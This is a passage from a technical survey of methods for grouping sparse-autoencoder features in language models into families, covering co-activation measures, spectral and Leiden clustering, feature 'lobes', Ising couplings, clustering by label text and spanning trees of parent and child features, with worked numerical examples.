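| A and C (C only where A is) | 0.040 | 0.077 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.195 |
| D and E (rare, never together) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.996 | −0.002 |
| F and G (common, unrelated) | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.000 |

Jaccard and Dice rank feature pairs in the same order, because Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity. A Jaccard threshold of 0.5 selects the same pairs as a Dice threshold of 0.667. Both are high only if the two features are about equally common and usually appear together, so either can be used to find near-duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 between features with the same parent as a sign of possible redundancy. In an SAE for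 CLIP, a model of images and their captions, about 1,700 features had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

The overlap coefficient does not depend on how often the more common feature is active. It gives A and C the maximum score, so it can identify a specific feature nested within a general one. O'Neill and colleagues also start from co-occurrence when they build spanning trees of parent and child features. The drawback of the overlap coefficient is that a feature active in only one block scores 1 with every other feature in that block, and any rare feature scores close to 1 with a feature active nearly everywhere.

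Simple matching is the least suitable measure for a sparse dictionary because it counts shared absence as agreement, and most features are absent from most stretches. D and E are never active together, yet they have the highest simple matching score. A clustering algorithm that uses this measure will tend to group rare features together because they are rare.

Phi is the correlation coefficient between two on/off records. By chance, A and B would be active together in 500 × 400 / 10,000 = 20 blocks. They are active together in 300, so their phi is high. F and G are active together as often as expected by chance, so their phi is zero, although their Jaccard similarity is above 0.8. Phi cannot reach 1 when one feature is more common than the other. The 0.195 for A and C is the highest value possible for features active in 500 and 20 blocks, so grouping by phi, like grouping by Jaccard, separates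 a general feature from its rare special cases.

An analyst who prefers Jaccard can correct for frequency in other ways. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses Jaccard to match features between dictionaries, draws 20 random sets the same size as each feature's record to show how low a score rarity alone would produce. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with very common features by dropping those active on more than 1% of tokens before it forms groups, which it then tests by intervening on the model. Very common features make up a substantial part of most dictionaries' output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examines SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features and finds that the ten most frequently active features account for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input.

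### From scores to groups

The simplest way to turn scores into groups is single linkage with a threshold, which carries the same risk here as with cosines.

Spectral clustering, which Engels and colleagues applied to decoder directions, uses all the scores at once. Let $A$ be the table of scores between features, called the affinity matrix, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix whose entry $D_{ii}$ is the sum of row $i$, that is, feature $i$'s total affinity to all the others. The algorithm computes

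$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2}$$

and finds the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, where $k$ is the number of groups the analyst has asked for. Each eigenvector has one entry per feature, so the $k$ eigenvectors together give every feature $k$ coordinates. K-means then groups the features by these coordinates.

A case with four features shows why this works. Let features 1 and 2 have an affinity of 0.8, features 3 and 4 also 0.8, and every other pair 0.1. Each row then sums to 1. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same entry for all four features, so it does not separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, with the eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1), which puts the two pairs on opposite sides of zero. The other two eigenvalues are both 1.8. If the affinity between the two pairs were 0, the second eigenvalue would be 0 as well. Small eigenvalues thus correspond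 to divisions between groups with little affinity between them, and the position of a jump in the sorted eigenvalues, here from 0.4 to 1.8, suggests how many groups the data contain.

Separating a single feature from the rest loses little affinity, but the row sums in $D$ penalize groups with little total affinity, so spectral clustering usually returns larger groups than a simple threshold does. It returns $k$ groups whether or not the data contain that many. The standard method is also designed for nonnegative affinities, while phi and the cosine can be negative. Setting negative scores to zero is a common fix, but it discards the information that two features tend not to be active together.

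A third approach leaves the number of groups to the algorithm. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, applied it to a dictionary of about 65,000 features in order to find out which behaviors a set of training examples rewards. They scored each pair by the mutual information between the two features' on/off records, normalized by the entropies of those records:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MI}}(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{MI}(i,j)}{\sqrt{H_i H_j}}$$

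On the worked example, this gives 0.43 for A and B and 0.11 for A and C. The team kept the top 1% of pairs, which left about 21 million links, or about 650 per feature. The Leiden algorithm then grouped the features into communities, which are sets of features with more links among themselves than expected from their total numbers of links. Dropping communities of fewer than four features left 814 groups. Mutual information can also be high when one feature tends to be active where the other is inactive, and a feature and its exact opposite score 1. For rare features, however, this part of the score is nearly zero, and D and E score less than 0.001.

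### Small clusters on single tokens

In a project from a summer 2024 research program, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for clusters of features that were active on the same token, the smallest window possible. They used published SAEs for GPT-2 Small, including a series for layer 8 with 768 to 49,152 features, and dictionaries of about 16,000 features for four layers of Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2, they ignored activations below 1.5. They computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of features, linked the pairs above a threshold, and searched for a threshold at which the largest connected set had no more than 200 features. Most features had no links and remained single.

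This search at first failed in Gemma because many features were active together on the special token that opens every text, which pushed the threshold very high. The team therefore left special tokens out of the counts, and anyone repeating the method should do the same.

To see what a cluster represents, Clarke and colleagues collected texts that activate its features and described each text using only those features' activation strengths. They then plotted the texts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The interpretable clusters fell into two types, which they call compositional and ambiguous.

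In a compositional cluster, the combination of active features carries information that no single feature does. A cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has eight features for days of the week. Seven are each active on one day, and the plot shows the days in order around a ring. The eighth, when active with one of the other seven, indicates that the token has no leading space, although it looks like a second Tuesday feature from its strongest examples alone. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a leading space. Similar clusters have one shared feature that separates "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, or "German" from "Germans".

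The shared feature also explains how a token-level method could group the days of the week. The features for different days would have few direct links to each other, but each is active together with the shared feature. A family of alternatives therefore depends on a shared feature to connect its members, and a member that is seldom active with it drops out. This may be why the cluster of months lacks May, whose feature is in the dictionary but ended up isolated.

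A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma is active on the word "of" after expressions of quantity. One feature is active in all these cases, and others are active on "one of", "some of" or "all of". For quantities between "some" and "all", the "some of" and "all of" features are active together, and their relative strength depends on the quantity. The "some of" feature is stronger on "many of", and the "all of" feature is stronger on "almost all of". In a sparser SAE for the same layer, with an average of 22 active features per token instead of about 80, a similar cluster formed more separate categories.

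Another compositional case consists of only five features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which are active inside the random-looking strings at the end of social-media web addresses. Four of them are active at different distances from the start of the string, so together they may indicate a character's position. Clarke and colleagues have not checked how precisely they do so. They point out that a larger SAE could give each position its own feature, in which case the combination would be a result of the dictionary's small size.

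The ambiguous clusters form around words with several uses. One in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has features for "how" used to ask a question ("How did you guys meet?"), to express degree ("how difficult this issue is") and to describe manner ("guidelines on how doctors can ethically use"). The features for different uses are active together on texts that are hard to classify, such as "how I train you". A Gemma cluster similarly covers the possessive "'s", with features for named people, for people in a role such as "plaintiffs", and for things.

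Clarke and colleagues suggest that such mixtures may represent the model's uncertainty about the reading. The plots are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because activation strengths determine where each text goes, so a text halfway between two extremes has intermediate strengths by construction. The texts in the middle also seem ambiguous to a reader, which adds some support, but the team judged this by looking at examples. Its search for clusters was not exhaustive. In Gemma, it examined clusters of five to seven features, and it reports that Gemma's clusters were generally harder to interpret. The study establishes that interpretable co-activation clusters exist, but, as with the HDBSCAN clusters of decoder directions, there is no estimate of how common they are.

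The effect of dictionary size is better documented. Clarke and colleagues compared how often features were active together with the number expected if they were independent. Many pairs were active together less often than expected and some more often. As the dictionary grew, this excess co-activation became less frequent and clusters became smaller. This is partly because the number of active features in GPT-2 levels off at around 30 per token, so in a dictionary of 24,576 an average pair would be active together only about three times in the team's sample of two million tokens. The threshold search may also settle on a different value for each dictionary, which makes cluster sizes hard to compare. Still, as the team suggests, a broad "red" feature and a broad "circle" feature in a small dictionary could become one "red circle" feature in a large one, and their co-activation would then disappear.

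### Lobes

Li and colleagues applied the same approach with a wider window and fewer, larger groups. They asked whether features active in the same documents also lie close together in decoder space, as neurons with related functions do in animal brains. They call the groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain, and form them without using any information about decoder directions.

They studied an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 41 active features per token. The text came from the Pile, a public collection that labels each document with its source. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, took at most 1,024 tokens from each, and split these into blocks of 256, for at most 200,000 blocks. A feature counted as active in a block if it exceeded 1 on any token in the block. They computed all five affinity measures from the counts and applied spectral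 clustering to each.

With phi as the measure and the number of groups set to two, the algorithm split the dictionary into roughly equal halves. With the number set to three, it mainly divided one of these halves again. To identify what each lobe represented, Li and colleagues ran another 10,000 documents through the model. For each block, they recorded which lobe had the highest proportion of its features active, then totaled the results by type of document. In the two-way division, one lobe had the highest proportion mostly on code and mathematics, and the other mostly on English prose. In the three-way division, the prose features separated into a lobe for short texts and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and a lobe for long scientific papers.

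This way of naming is reasonable but exaggerates the contrast between lobes. If 6% of one lobe's features are active in a block and 5% of another's are, the block counts only toward the first lobe. The names also describe documents rather than features. A punctuation feature may belong to the code lobe because code contains a lot of punctuation, even if the feature's own label doesn't mention code.

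The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures, so it does not depend on which of them is used. Li and colleagues measured the match with decoder geometry in two ways, and phi gave the closest match.

For one test, they also clustered the features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and compared the two sets of groups by adjusted mutual information. This score corrects the mutual information between two groupings for the amount that chance would produce:

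$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{\mathrm{MI} - E[\mathrm{MI}]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_1 + H_2) - E[\mathrm{MI}]}$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two groupings, and $E[\mathrm{MI}]$ is the average mutual information when group labels are assigned at random. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. As a control, the team shuffled the labels of the cosine groups. The observed score was 954 standard deviations above the mean score with shuffled labels.

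The other test trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, then measured balanced accuracy on the remaining 20%. Balanced accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher with the real decoder directions than in a control that replaced them all with random ones.

### What the tests against chance leave open

Both tests reject the hypothesis that lobes are scattered randomly through decoder space, by margins too large to attribute to luck or sample size. But the number of standard deviations measures how certain a relation is, and with 16,000 features even a weak relation is certain, so these results don't show that the relation is strong.

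The result is 954 standard deviations above chance partly because the dictionary is large. Suppose that each grouping divides 16,384 features into two equal halves. By the usual large-sample approximation, AMI after shuffling then has a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so a result 954 standard deviations above chance would be an AMI of only about 0.06. The two groupings would agree on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal groups, the same 954 would correspond to an AMI of about 0.16. These figures are rough because real groups are unequal. AMI is a better number to compare between studies than the number of standard deviations.

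The logistic regression finds a flat boundary between code features and prose features, which shows that the two sets differ along some direction. They could differ this way without either set forming the compact clump, surrounded by empty space, that the word "lobe" suggests.

Frequency may also explain part of the match. If common features have similar decoder directions and also end up in the same lobe, the two groupings will agree even if subject matter plays no role. Phi removes the simplest version of this problem, since unrelated common features score zero. Shuffling labels only among features of similar frequency would be a stricter control than shuffling them among all features.

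Neither test can determine the number of lobes. The analyst sets it in advance, and two and three both gave interpretable results. The three-way division mainly splits the prose half, so the lobes look more like a hierarchy of topics than a fixed set of parts. Li and colleagues leave open whether any one scale of grouping is the natural one, and in their abstract they limit the claim about geometry to groups "at coarse enough scale".

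The most important open question is whether a lobe is more than a topic in the corpus. The Pile contains a lot of code and scientific writing. Any two features that respond mainly to code will share blocks, even if the model never uses them together, so a code lobe was almost certain to appear in the counts. The lobes' names also came from the Pile's document types. A different mixture of sources, such as news, poetry and medical records, might well have produced different lobes from the same dictionary.

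The match with decoder geometry is the part of the result that the corpus alone does not guarantee, but it could have a modest explanation. If features that are active in code each include a small component for "this is code", they will have slightly higher cosines with one another and lie on one side of a flat boundary. Absorption shows that decoder directions can pick up such components from concepts that occur with them. These shared components would be a real property of the dictionary, but they would not make the code lobe a working part of the model in the way that Broca's area, an example Li and colleagues give, is a working part of the brain. Repeating the analysis on other corpora, or within one type of document, would help show whether the lobe is a working part of the model or only reflects shared components.

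Bhalla and colleagues, in their work on concept manifolds, describe the same problem for smaller groups. Raw co-activation mixes features that jointly represent one quantity with concepts that merely tend to occur in the same texts, and features that are active everywhere dominate the counts. Their remedy is the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity the probability

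$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the tendency of two features to be active together, or to avoid each other, given the state of all the others. If A accompanies B only because both accompany a third feature, their coupling should be close to zero even though their phi is high. Positive couplings throughout a group indicate that its features jointly span one quantity, while strong negative couplings indicate that they tile it.

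On an SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered temperature, colors and political bias as separate groups. It also found a group the team had not known about, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of after-the-fact grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the couplings less clear.

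The Ising model removes only the indirect associations that other features in the dictionary explain. If two concepts co-occur in the corpus for a reason that no feature captures, the model still couples them. Negative couplings between rare features are also hard to estimate. Two independent features that are each active on one token in 10,000 would be active together on average once in 100 million tokens, so even a large sample can hardly show that they co-occur less often than chance, unless a third feature picks out the contexts in which either could occur.

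### Agreement between geometry and co-activation

Mathematically, neither criterion constrains the other. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove this for decoder cosine and a measure of co-activation that takes activation strength into account:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(i,j) = \frac{E[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{E[f_i^2]\,E[f_j^2]}}$$

Even if an SAE reconstructs its input perfectly, the cosine between two features' vectors can be 1 while their co-activation is 0, or the reverse. The first happens when the features write the same vector on separate sets of inputs. The second happens when they are active on the same inputs with proportional strengths but write perpendicular vectors. Any agreement between the two measures is therefore an empirical finding about the particular trained dictionary.

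Suvorikova and colleagues also show how the two combine in a simple case. Suppose the rest of the model transforms an activation into its output by a fixed linear map $J$, and define the causal similarity of two features by how similarly the output changes, input by input, when each is removed. Then

$$s_{\mathrm{causal}}(i,j) = \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(i,j)\,\cos(J d_i,\, J d_j)$$

With a co-activation of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.8 after the map, the causal similarity is 0.72. Features that are never active together have a causal similarity of zero, however close their directions are. Features with perpendicular directions can have a high causal similarity if $J$ maps them to similar directions. Real language models are not linear, so the equation holds only approximately and for small changes. It still suggests that two features should be treated as duplicates only if they score high on both criteria.

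The two criteria agree to some extent in real dictionaries. Li and colleagues computed phi between each feature and its nearest neighbors by decoder cosine, and found higher values than for random pairs. The relation was clear in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and weaker in layer 0, where many features respond to single tokens.

Grouping features that are active together can still leave out a member of a family. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster in layer 0 of Gemma that covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activations, to find the direction for number words. The feature most similar to that direction responds most strongly to "one", but it was missing from the cluster because it was rarely active with the others. The team suspects absorption, with the other number words sharing features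 while "one" has its own. Grouping by decoder direction might have kept the set complete. However, in the nine-feature comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, conditional co-activation found the groups that decoder cosine missed.

Cosine similarity and co-activation are more informative together than either is alone. If both the cosine and the token-level Jaccard similarity are high, the features are probably near-duplicates. A high cosine with almost no shared tokens suggests that the features are alternatives, such as neighboring days, or that this is a case of absorption. If the features often activate on the same token but their cosine is near zero, they may represent two properties of that token or two dimensions of one quantity. If the cosine is low and the features activate together only within blocks or documents, they are most likely connected by a shared topic, and the analyst should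 check whether the connection persists in a different corpus.

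## Grouping features by the text of their labels

Features can also be grouped by the text of their labels alone, without using the SAE's decoder directions or activation counts. A language model first writes a label for every feature. A text-embedding model then turns each label into a vector, placing labels with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm such as k-means or HDBSCAN groups the vectors. "Dates that mention Tuesday" and "days of the week" get similar vectors even though they share no important words.

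Labeling is the main cost. At EleutherAI's rate, labeling and scoring 16,384 features costs about \$14. Once the labels exist, grouping them doesn't require access to the model. Labels from different layers, dictionaries or models can be clustered together, whereas the decoder directions of two models have no common coordinates. Label embeddings also make a dictionary searchable by meaning. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, which takes concept words such as "dog" and by default shows the features whose labels have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with them. *ConceptViz* (2025) also starts from a concept and displays clusters of features with topic terms at their centers. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool for browsing families of labeled features.

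The model's weights and activations affect the clusters only through the labels, so the clustering loses whatever the labels omit. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, a label can describe either the texts that activate a feature or the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. A feature that is active on the word "Texas" and a feature that makes the model write "Texas" could therefore have the same label, even though they have different functions. Labels about praise and criticism may also have similar embeddings because the two subjects come up in the same discussions, even if the features push the model's output in opposite directions.

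### Letting a language model form the groups

A language model can also form the groups itself. It can use the texts on which each feature is active and the tokens the feature promotes, as well as the labels. All of this has to fit into the model's context window, so the method suits small sets of features, such as those in an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* introduced these graphs, which trace which features influence one another while a model processes a particular prompt. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph includes features for Dallas and Texas and features that promote "Austin".

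Researchers usually simplify such graphs by hand, collecting features with similar roles into "supernodes". They inspect each feature's activations, group features by intuition and revise the groups by trial and error. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, an informal post, quotes an estimate that this takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. A supernode differs from a family in the sense used so far because it can combine features from several layers and its members need only play the same role on one prompt.

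*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this work by giving the feature descriptions to a language model. The model first groups the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches of 50 and revises the result. It is instructed to separate features that promote a word from those that represent or suppress it, and to put weak or isolated features in an "Ungrouped" bin. On automated measures, the supernodes were as interpretable as those made by human annotators. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports a supernode for the intermediate step (Texas, in the Dallas example) on 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

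*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) directly compares grouping by a language model with other criteria, using it as a baseline for the paper's own method. For each feature, the prompt lists the tokens it promotes or suppresses and the texts on which it is active, which the model should treat as the best evidence. The model writes a one-sentence caption for every feature, groups features with similar concepts, grammatical roles or meanings, and returns the groups in a fixed format. It must produce a specified number of groups and put every feature into one of them, even a feature that resembles no other.

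Their own method uses no captions. It represents a feature by the model's internal states on the tokens where the feature is most active, weighted by activation strength. The distance between two features is the lowest total cost of moving one weighted set of states onto the other:

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c(z_p, z_q)$$

Here $z_p$ and $z_q$ are states that belong to features $i$ and $j$, $c$ is the distance between them, and $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from $z_p$ to $z_q$. Suppose that in one dimension, feature $i$ is equally active at positions 0 and 4, and feature $j$ is active only at position 2. Both have an average position of 2, but the transport distance between them is 2 because all the weight has to move two steps. Agglomerative clustering then uses these distances to group the features.

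Cao and colleagues tested the methods on graphs for 200 prompts, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. For each group, another language model read up to three of its features and wrote a caption for the group. The model then had to distinguish other members of the group from an equal number of features outside it, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Grouping method | Gemma, 50 features into 5 groups | GPT-2, 50 into 5 | Gemma, 200 into 20 | GPT-2, 200 into 20 |
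|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.605 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.737 |
| Language model | 0.582 | 0.654 | not run | not run |
| Decoder cosine | 0.519 | 0.690 | 0.552 | 0.718 |
| Distance between scaled decoder vectors | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.620 | 0.720 |

Most of these scores are closer to guessing than to perfect recognition. The language model did clearly better than decoder cosine on Gemma and slightly worse on GPT-2. Optimal transport scored higher than the language model on both, but the 90% confidence intervals overlap. The 200-feature graphs did not fit in the language model's context window, which is a serious limitation for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

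The results do not show which criterion works best within a single dictionary, because these graphs mix features from all layers. Cao and colleagues argue that decoder directions from different layers are hard to compare. This difficulty may hurt the cosine method less in GPT-2, where the SAEs reconstruct the running total that every layer adds to, than in Gemma, where they reconstruct the separate output of one block in each layer.

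Another of their experiments tested distinctions that captions can easily miss. They plotted the activations of features in one Gemma layer on all 100 sums from "0+0=" to "9+9=". One feature, for example, is active only when the first number is 5, but a caption might simply call it "addition". Ten volunteers compared matches between similar features without knowing which method had produced them, and rated the optimal-transport matches well above those of the other methods, which included a language model choosing from a list of captions.

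Cao and colleagues also compared their groups with hand-made supernodes. The two were similar on the Dallas prompt, and on a prompt about opposites their method found groups that the manual version lacked. They did not measure how closely the two agreed. They then looked for features that share a supernode across many prompts, scored each pair by Jaccard similarity and applied spectral clustering. On prompts with incrementing sequences, this produced one group for opening parentheses and another for recognizing repeated patterns. These groups are closer to families than supernodes from a single prompt are.

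Other researchers group features into supernodes by what the features do. *ADAG* (2026) compares features by how strongly the input drives them and by how they contribute to the output, which gives each pair two similarities. It sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean. A pair with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3 scores 0.45, while a pair with 0.9 and −0.6 scores 0, which keeps the two features apart. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by fixed rules about their role and the word on which they peak. Its causal test suppresses the features for one entity, amplifies those for another and checks whether the answer changes to match. The control changes equally influential features chosen without regard to concept. A caption test cannot provide this kind of evidence, because a group may be easy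 to describe and still have no common effect.

### Merging features into topics

A label can be a probability distribution over words instead of a sentence. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, label each feature this way and merge similar features into topics. Their SAEs take one embedding for a whole document or image as input, so the features represent themes rather than properties of single tokens.

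To find the distributions, they maximize the probability of the words in each document $D$:

$$P(D) = \prod_{w \in D} \Big[\pi P_0(w) + (1-\pi) \sum_k \theta_k B_{k,w}\Big]$$

Here $\theta_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the document's total activation, and $B_{k,w}$ is the probability of word $w$ under that feature. The background term $P_0(w)$, with a weight $\pi$ of 0.3, accounts for words that are common everywhere, so the features don't need to model them. The method then drops each feature's least likely words and averages the embeddings of the rest, weighted by $B$, to get a vector for the feature. K-means groups these vectors into as many topics as the analyst wants, giving more weight to frequent features.

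A merged topic's word distribution is also an average of its features' distributions, weighted by frequency. If one feature has an average share of 3% and gives "goal" a probability of 0.10, and another has a share of 1% and gives it 0.02, the merged topic gives "goal" a probability of 0.08. Rare features have little influence on the merged topic's description.

Girrbach and Akata also offer a theoretical reason to treat features as topics. If a document's embedding is the sum of many small contributions from topics with fixed directions, plus noise, then under suitable assumptions the most probable topic strengths are those that minimize the SAE's loss. One of these assumptions is that the topics' strengths are independent of each other, which is unlikely for features that often activate together.

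One study merged dictionaries of 3,072 features into 50 to 500 topics on five collections of reviews, news and tweets. A language model then saw five of a topic's top words and one word from another topic, and had to pick out the intruder. The model succeeded 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500, where random guessing would succeed 17% of the time. With topics from the best of eight other topic models, it succeeded 45% and 32% of the time.

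A coherent list of words can still describe the documents poorly. When the judge saw a document and a topic active on it, it called the topic relevant only 38% of the time on average, though this was still higher than the best competing model's 29%. Girrbach and Akata note that active topics are often broad. The relevance rate rose from 34% with 50 topics to 44% with 500, while success at finding intruders fell. An analyst who chooses the number of families to get coherent names may therefore end up with families that fit the texts less well.

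### How bad labels produce bad families

Shared wording can make unrelated labels appear similar. If every label begins with "This feature activates on text related to", that phrase raises the cosine between every pair of labels, just as a component shared by all decoder directions does. Signs of this problem are a high average cosine between randomly chosen labels and families whose members have the same phrasing but different subjects. The simplest remedy is to delete the standard opening before embedding, and subtracting the average label vector also helps. The background term of Girrbach and Akata serves a similar purpose for word distributions, but it can remove too much. With 50 topics, raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.9 made the topics more distinct but lowered their average coherence rating from 78 to 70 out of 100.

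Vague labels are likely to form one large cluster. A label such as "Common words in various contexts" could describe thousands of features that have nothing else in common. Such a cluster should have low detection scores and little similarity among its members in decoder direction or co-activation. It is best to treat it as a list of features that need new labels. Girrbach and Akata saw a related problem with images, where features that are hard to describe became associated with very frequent words.

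A label can also be precise but true only of a feature's strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. An informal post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that most texts that activate it have nothing to do with the bridge, and estimates by eye from a graph that the label fits less than 10% of the activations. A commenter replied that weak activations affect the model's output less, so weighting each activation by its strength would be fairer. Even so, a family of San Francisco landmarks that includes this feature would be active on many texts about other things. The problem shows up as detection scores that are high for strong activations and low for weak ones, so a test that uses only the strongest examples will miss it.

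Finally, two features for one concept may end up in different families because their labels emphasize different things. One base64 feature might be labeled "random-looking letters and digits" and another "encoded attachments in emails". A sign of this is that two features have a high decoder cosine and a high token-level Jaccard similarity but belong to different families. The analyst can also relabel the features from a new sample of texts, repeat the clustering and count how many pairs from the same family stay together. If many pairs separate, the families depend on the wording of the labels.

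### One example under three criteria

This example uses four features, labeled "Monday", "Tuesday", "calendar" and "meeting". The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Jaccard in blocks of 256 tokens | Label cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Either day and calendar | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Either day and meeting | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
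| Calendar and meeting | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

With single linkage and a cosine threshold of 0.5, grouping by decoder direction joins only Monday and Tuesday. Grouping by co-activation with a Jaccard threshold of 0.3 adds "meeting", because people often name a day when they arrange a meeting, but leaves out "calendar", which is less common in those messages. Counting co-activation by single token instead of by block would probably leave all four features separate. Grouping by label with a threshold of 0.5 joins the two days with "calendar", which is close to them in meaning, and leaves out "meeting".

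The decoder family is useful for finding features with similar effects, the co-activation family for studying how the model processes emails about appointments, and the label family for searching for everything about dates. Only the label family can change while the SAE and the corpus stay the same. If a second labeling model called the calendar feature "scheduling software", the new label might be closer to "meeting" than to the days, and the feature would change families.

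## Families with a general feature and specific members

The label family in the last example contains "Monday", "Tuesday" and "calendar", but it doesn't mark "calendar" as the general feature. Cosine, Jaccard and phi can't identify the general feature because they are symmetric, so they give the same value whichever feature comes first. Separating a parent from its children requires a directional measure, such as the share of one feature's activations on which the other is also active. If "calendar" is active on 80% of the texts that activate "Monday", but "Monday" is active on only 10% of the texts that activate "calendar", then "calendar" is the likely parent.

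O'Neill and colleagues built families on this principle and took them through every step, from training the dictionary to scoring the finished descriptions.

### From paper abstracts to a tree

An OpenAI embedding model turned each of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts into one vector of 1,536 numbers. The team trained separate SAEs on the two collections, in three sizes: 3,072 features with 16 active per abstract, 6,144 with 32, and 9,216 with 64. Because each abstract has a single vector, features co-activate when they are active on the same abstract. The features represent topics, such as "Cosmic Microwave Background", or kinds of argument, such as "Critique or refutation of theories".

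GPT-4o wrote each label after reading the five abstracts that activated the feature most strongly and some that did not activate it. GPT-4o-mini then used the label to rate six abstracts, three of which activated the feature, giving its confidence from −1 to 1 that each one did. The grouping step included only features with an F1 score of at least 0.8 and a correlation at least that high between the confidence ratings and whether the abstract activated the feature.

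With six abstracts, this filter is strict but noisy. An F1 of 0.8 allows one mistake, and the correlation threshold allows that mistake only if the model's confidence in that prediction was low. But random predictions made with full confidence would still be right on all six abstracts for one feature in 64. In the machine-learning dictionaries, the median correlation was between 0.65 and 0.71, so the filter removed more than half of the features before grouping.

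For the remaining features, the team counted the abstracts that activate both $i$ and $j$ and divided by the number that activate $i$:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_{ii}}$$

Values below 0.1 became zero. In the largest dictionary, an average feature is active on 64/9,216, or 0.7%, of the abstracts, so the threshold is about 14 times the chance level. But for a feature active on more than 10% of all abstracts, the threshold has no effect, and that feature can become the parent of almost any other feature.

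The next step is to build a maximum spanning tree, which is the loop-free set of links with the largest total weight. The procedure goes through the links from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would close a loop. Each accepted link becomes an arrow from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. A feature with no incoming arrow is a root, and a family consists of a root and every feature that can be reached from it by following the arrows. A feature further down that has children also heads a smaller family.

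A spanning tree requires one weight per pair of features, but $C_{ij}$ and $C_{ji}$ differ, and the paper does not specify which it uses. The larger value is the sensible choice. Its denominator is the rarer feature's count, so it is the overlap coefficient from the section on co-activation. Dividing by the parent's count would delete the wrong links, because a child active on 200 of a parent's 10,000 abstracts would score 0.02 even if it never appeared without that parent.

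A strong parent hides the links among its children, so one pass is not enough. O'Neill and colleagues removed the parents, rebuilt the tree and collected the new families, for three rounds in total. If two families shared more than 60% of their combined members, the team treated them as duplicates. The first two or three rounds added many small families, but the number of new ones fell steeply after the third.

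### A worked example with five features

The table shows how many abstracts activate each of five hypothetical astronomy features and how many activate both features in each pair.

| Feature | Abstracts | With exoplanets | With transits | With atmospheres | With hot Jupiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exoplanets | 1,000 | | | | |
| Transits | 400 | 320 | | | |
| Atmospheres | 300 | 210 | 60 | | |
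| Hot Jupiters | 200 | 180 | 80 | 70 | |
| Stellar flares | 100 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 2 |

Each weight is the shared count divided by the count of the rarer feature. The exoplanet feature has weights of 0.90 with hot Jupiters, 0.80 with transits, 0.70 with atmospheres and 0.20 with flares. The hot Jupiter feature has weights of 0.40 with transits and 0.35 with atmospheres. The atmosphere feature has weights of 0.30 with flares and 0.20 with transits. The two remaining weights, 0.05 and 0.02, are below the threshold.

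In the first round, the algorithm accepts the links of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. It rejects the links of 0.40 and 0.35 because they would close loops, then accepts the link of 0.30, which connects the last feature. The arrows run from exoplanets to hot Jupiters, transits and atmospheres, and from atmospheres to flares. This gives one family of five features, with a smaller family of atmospheres and flares inside it.

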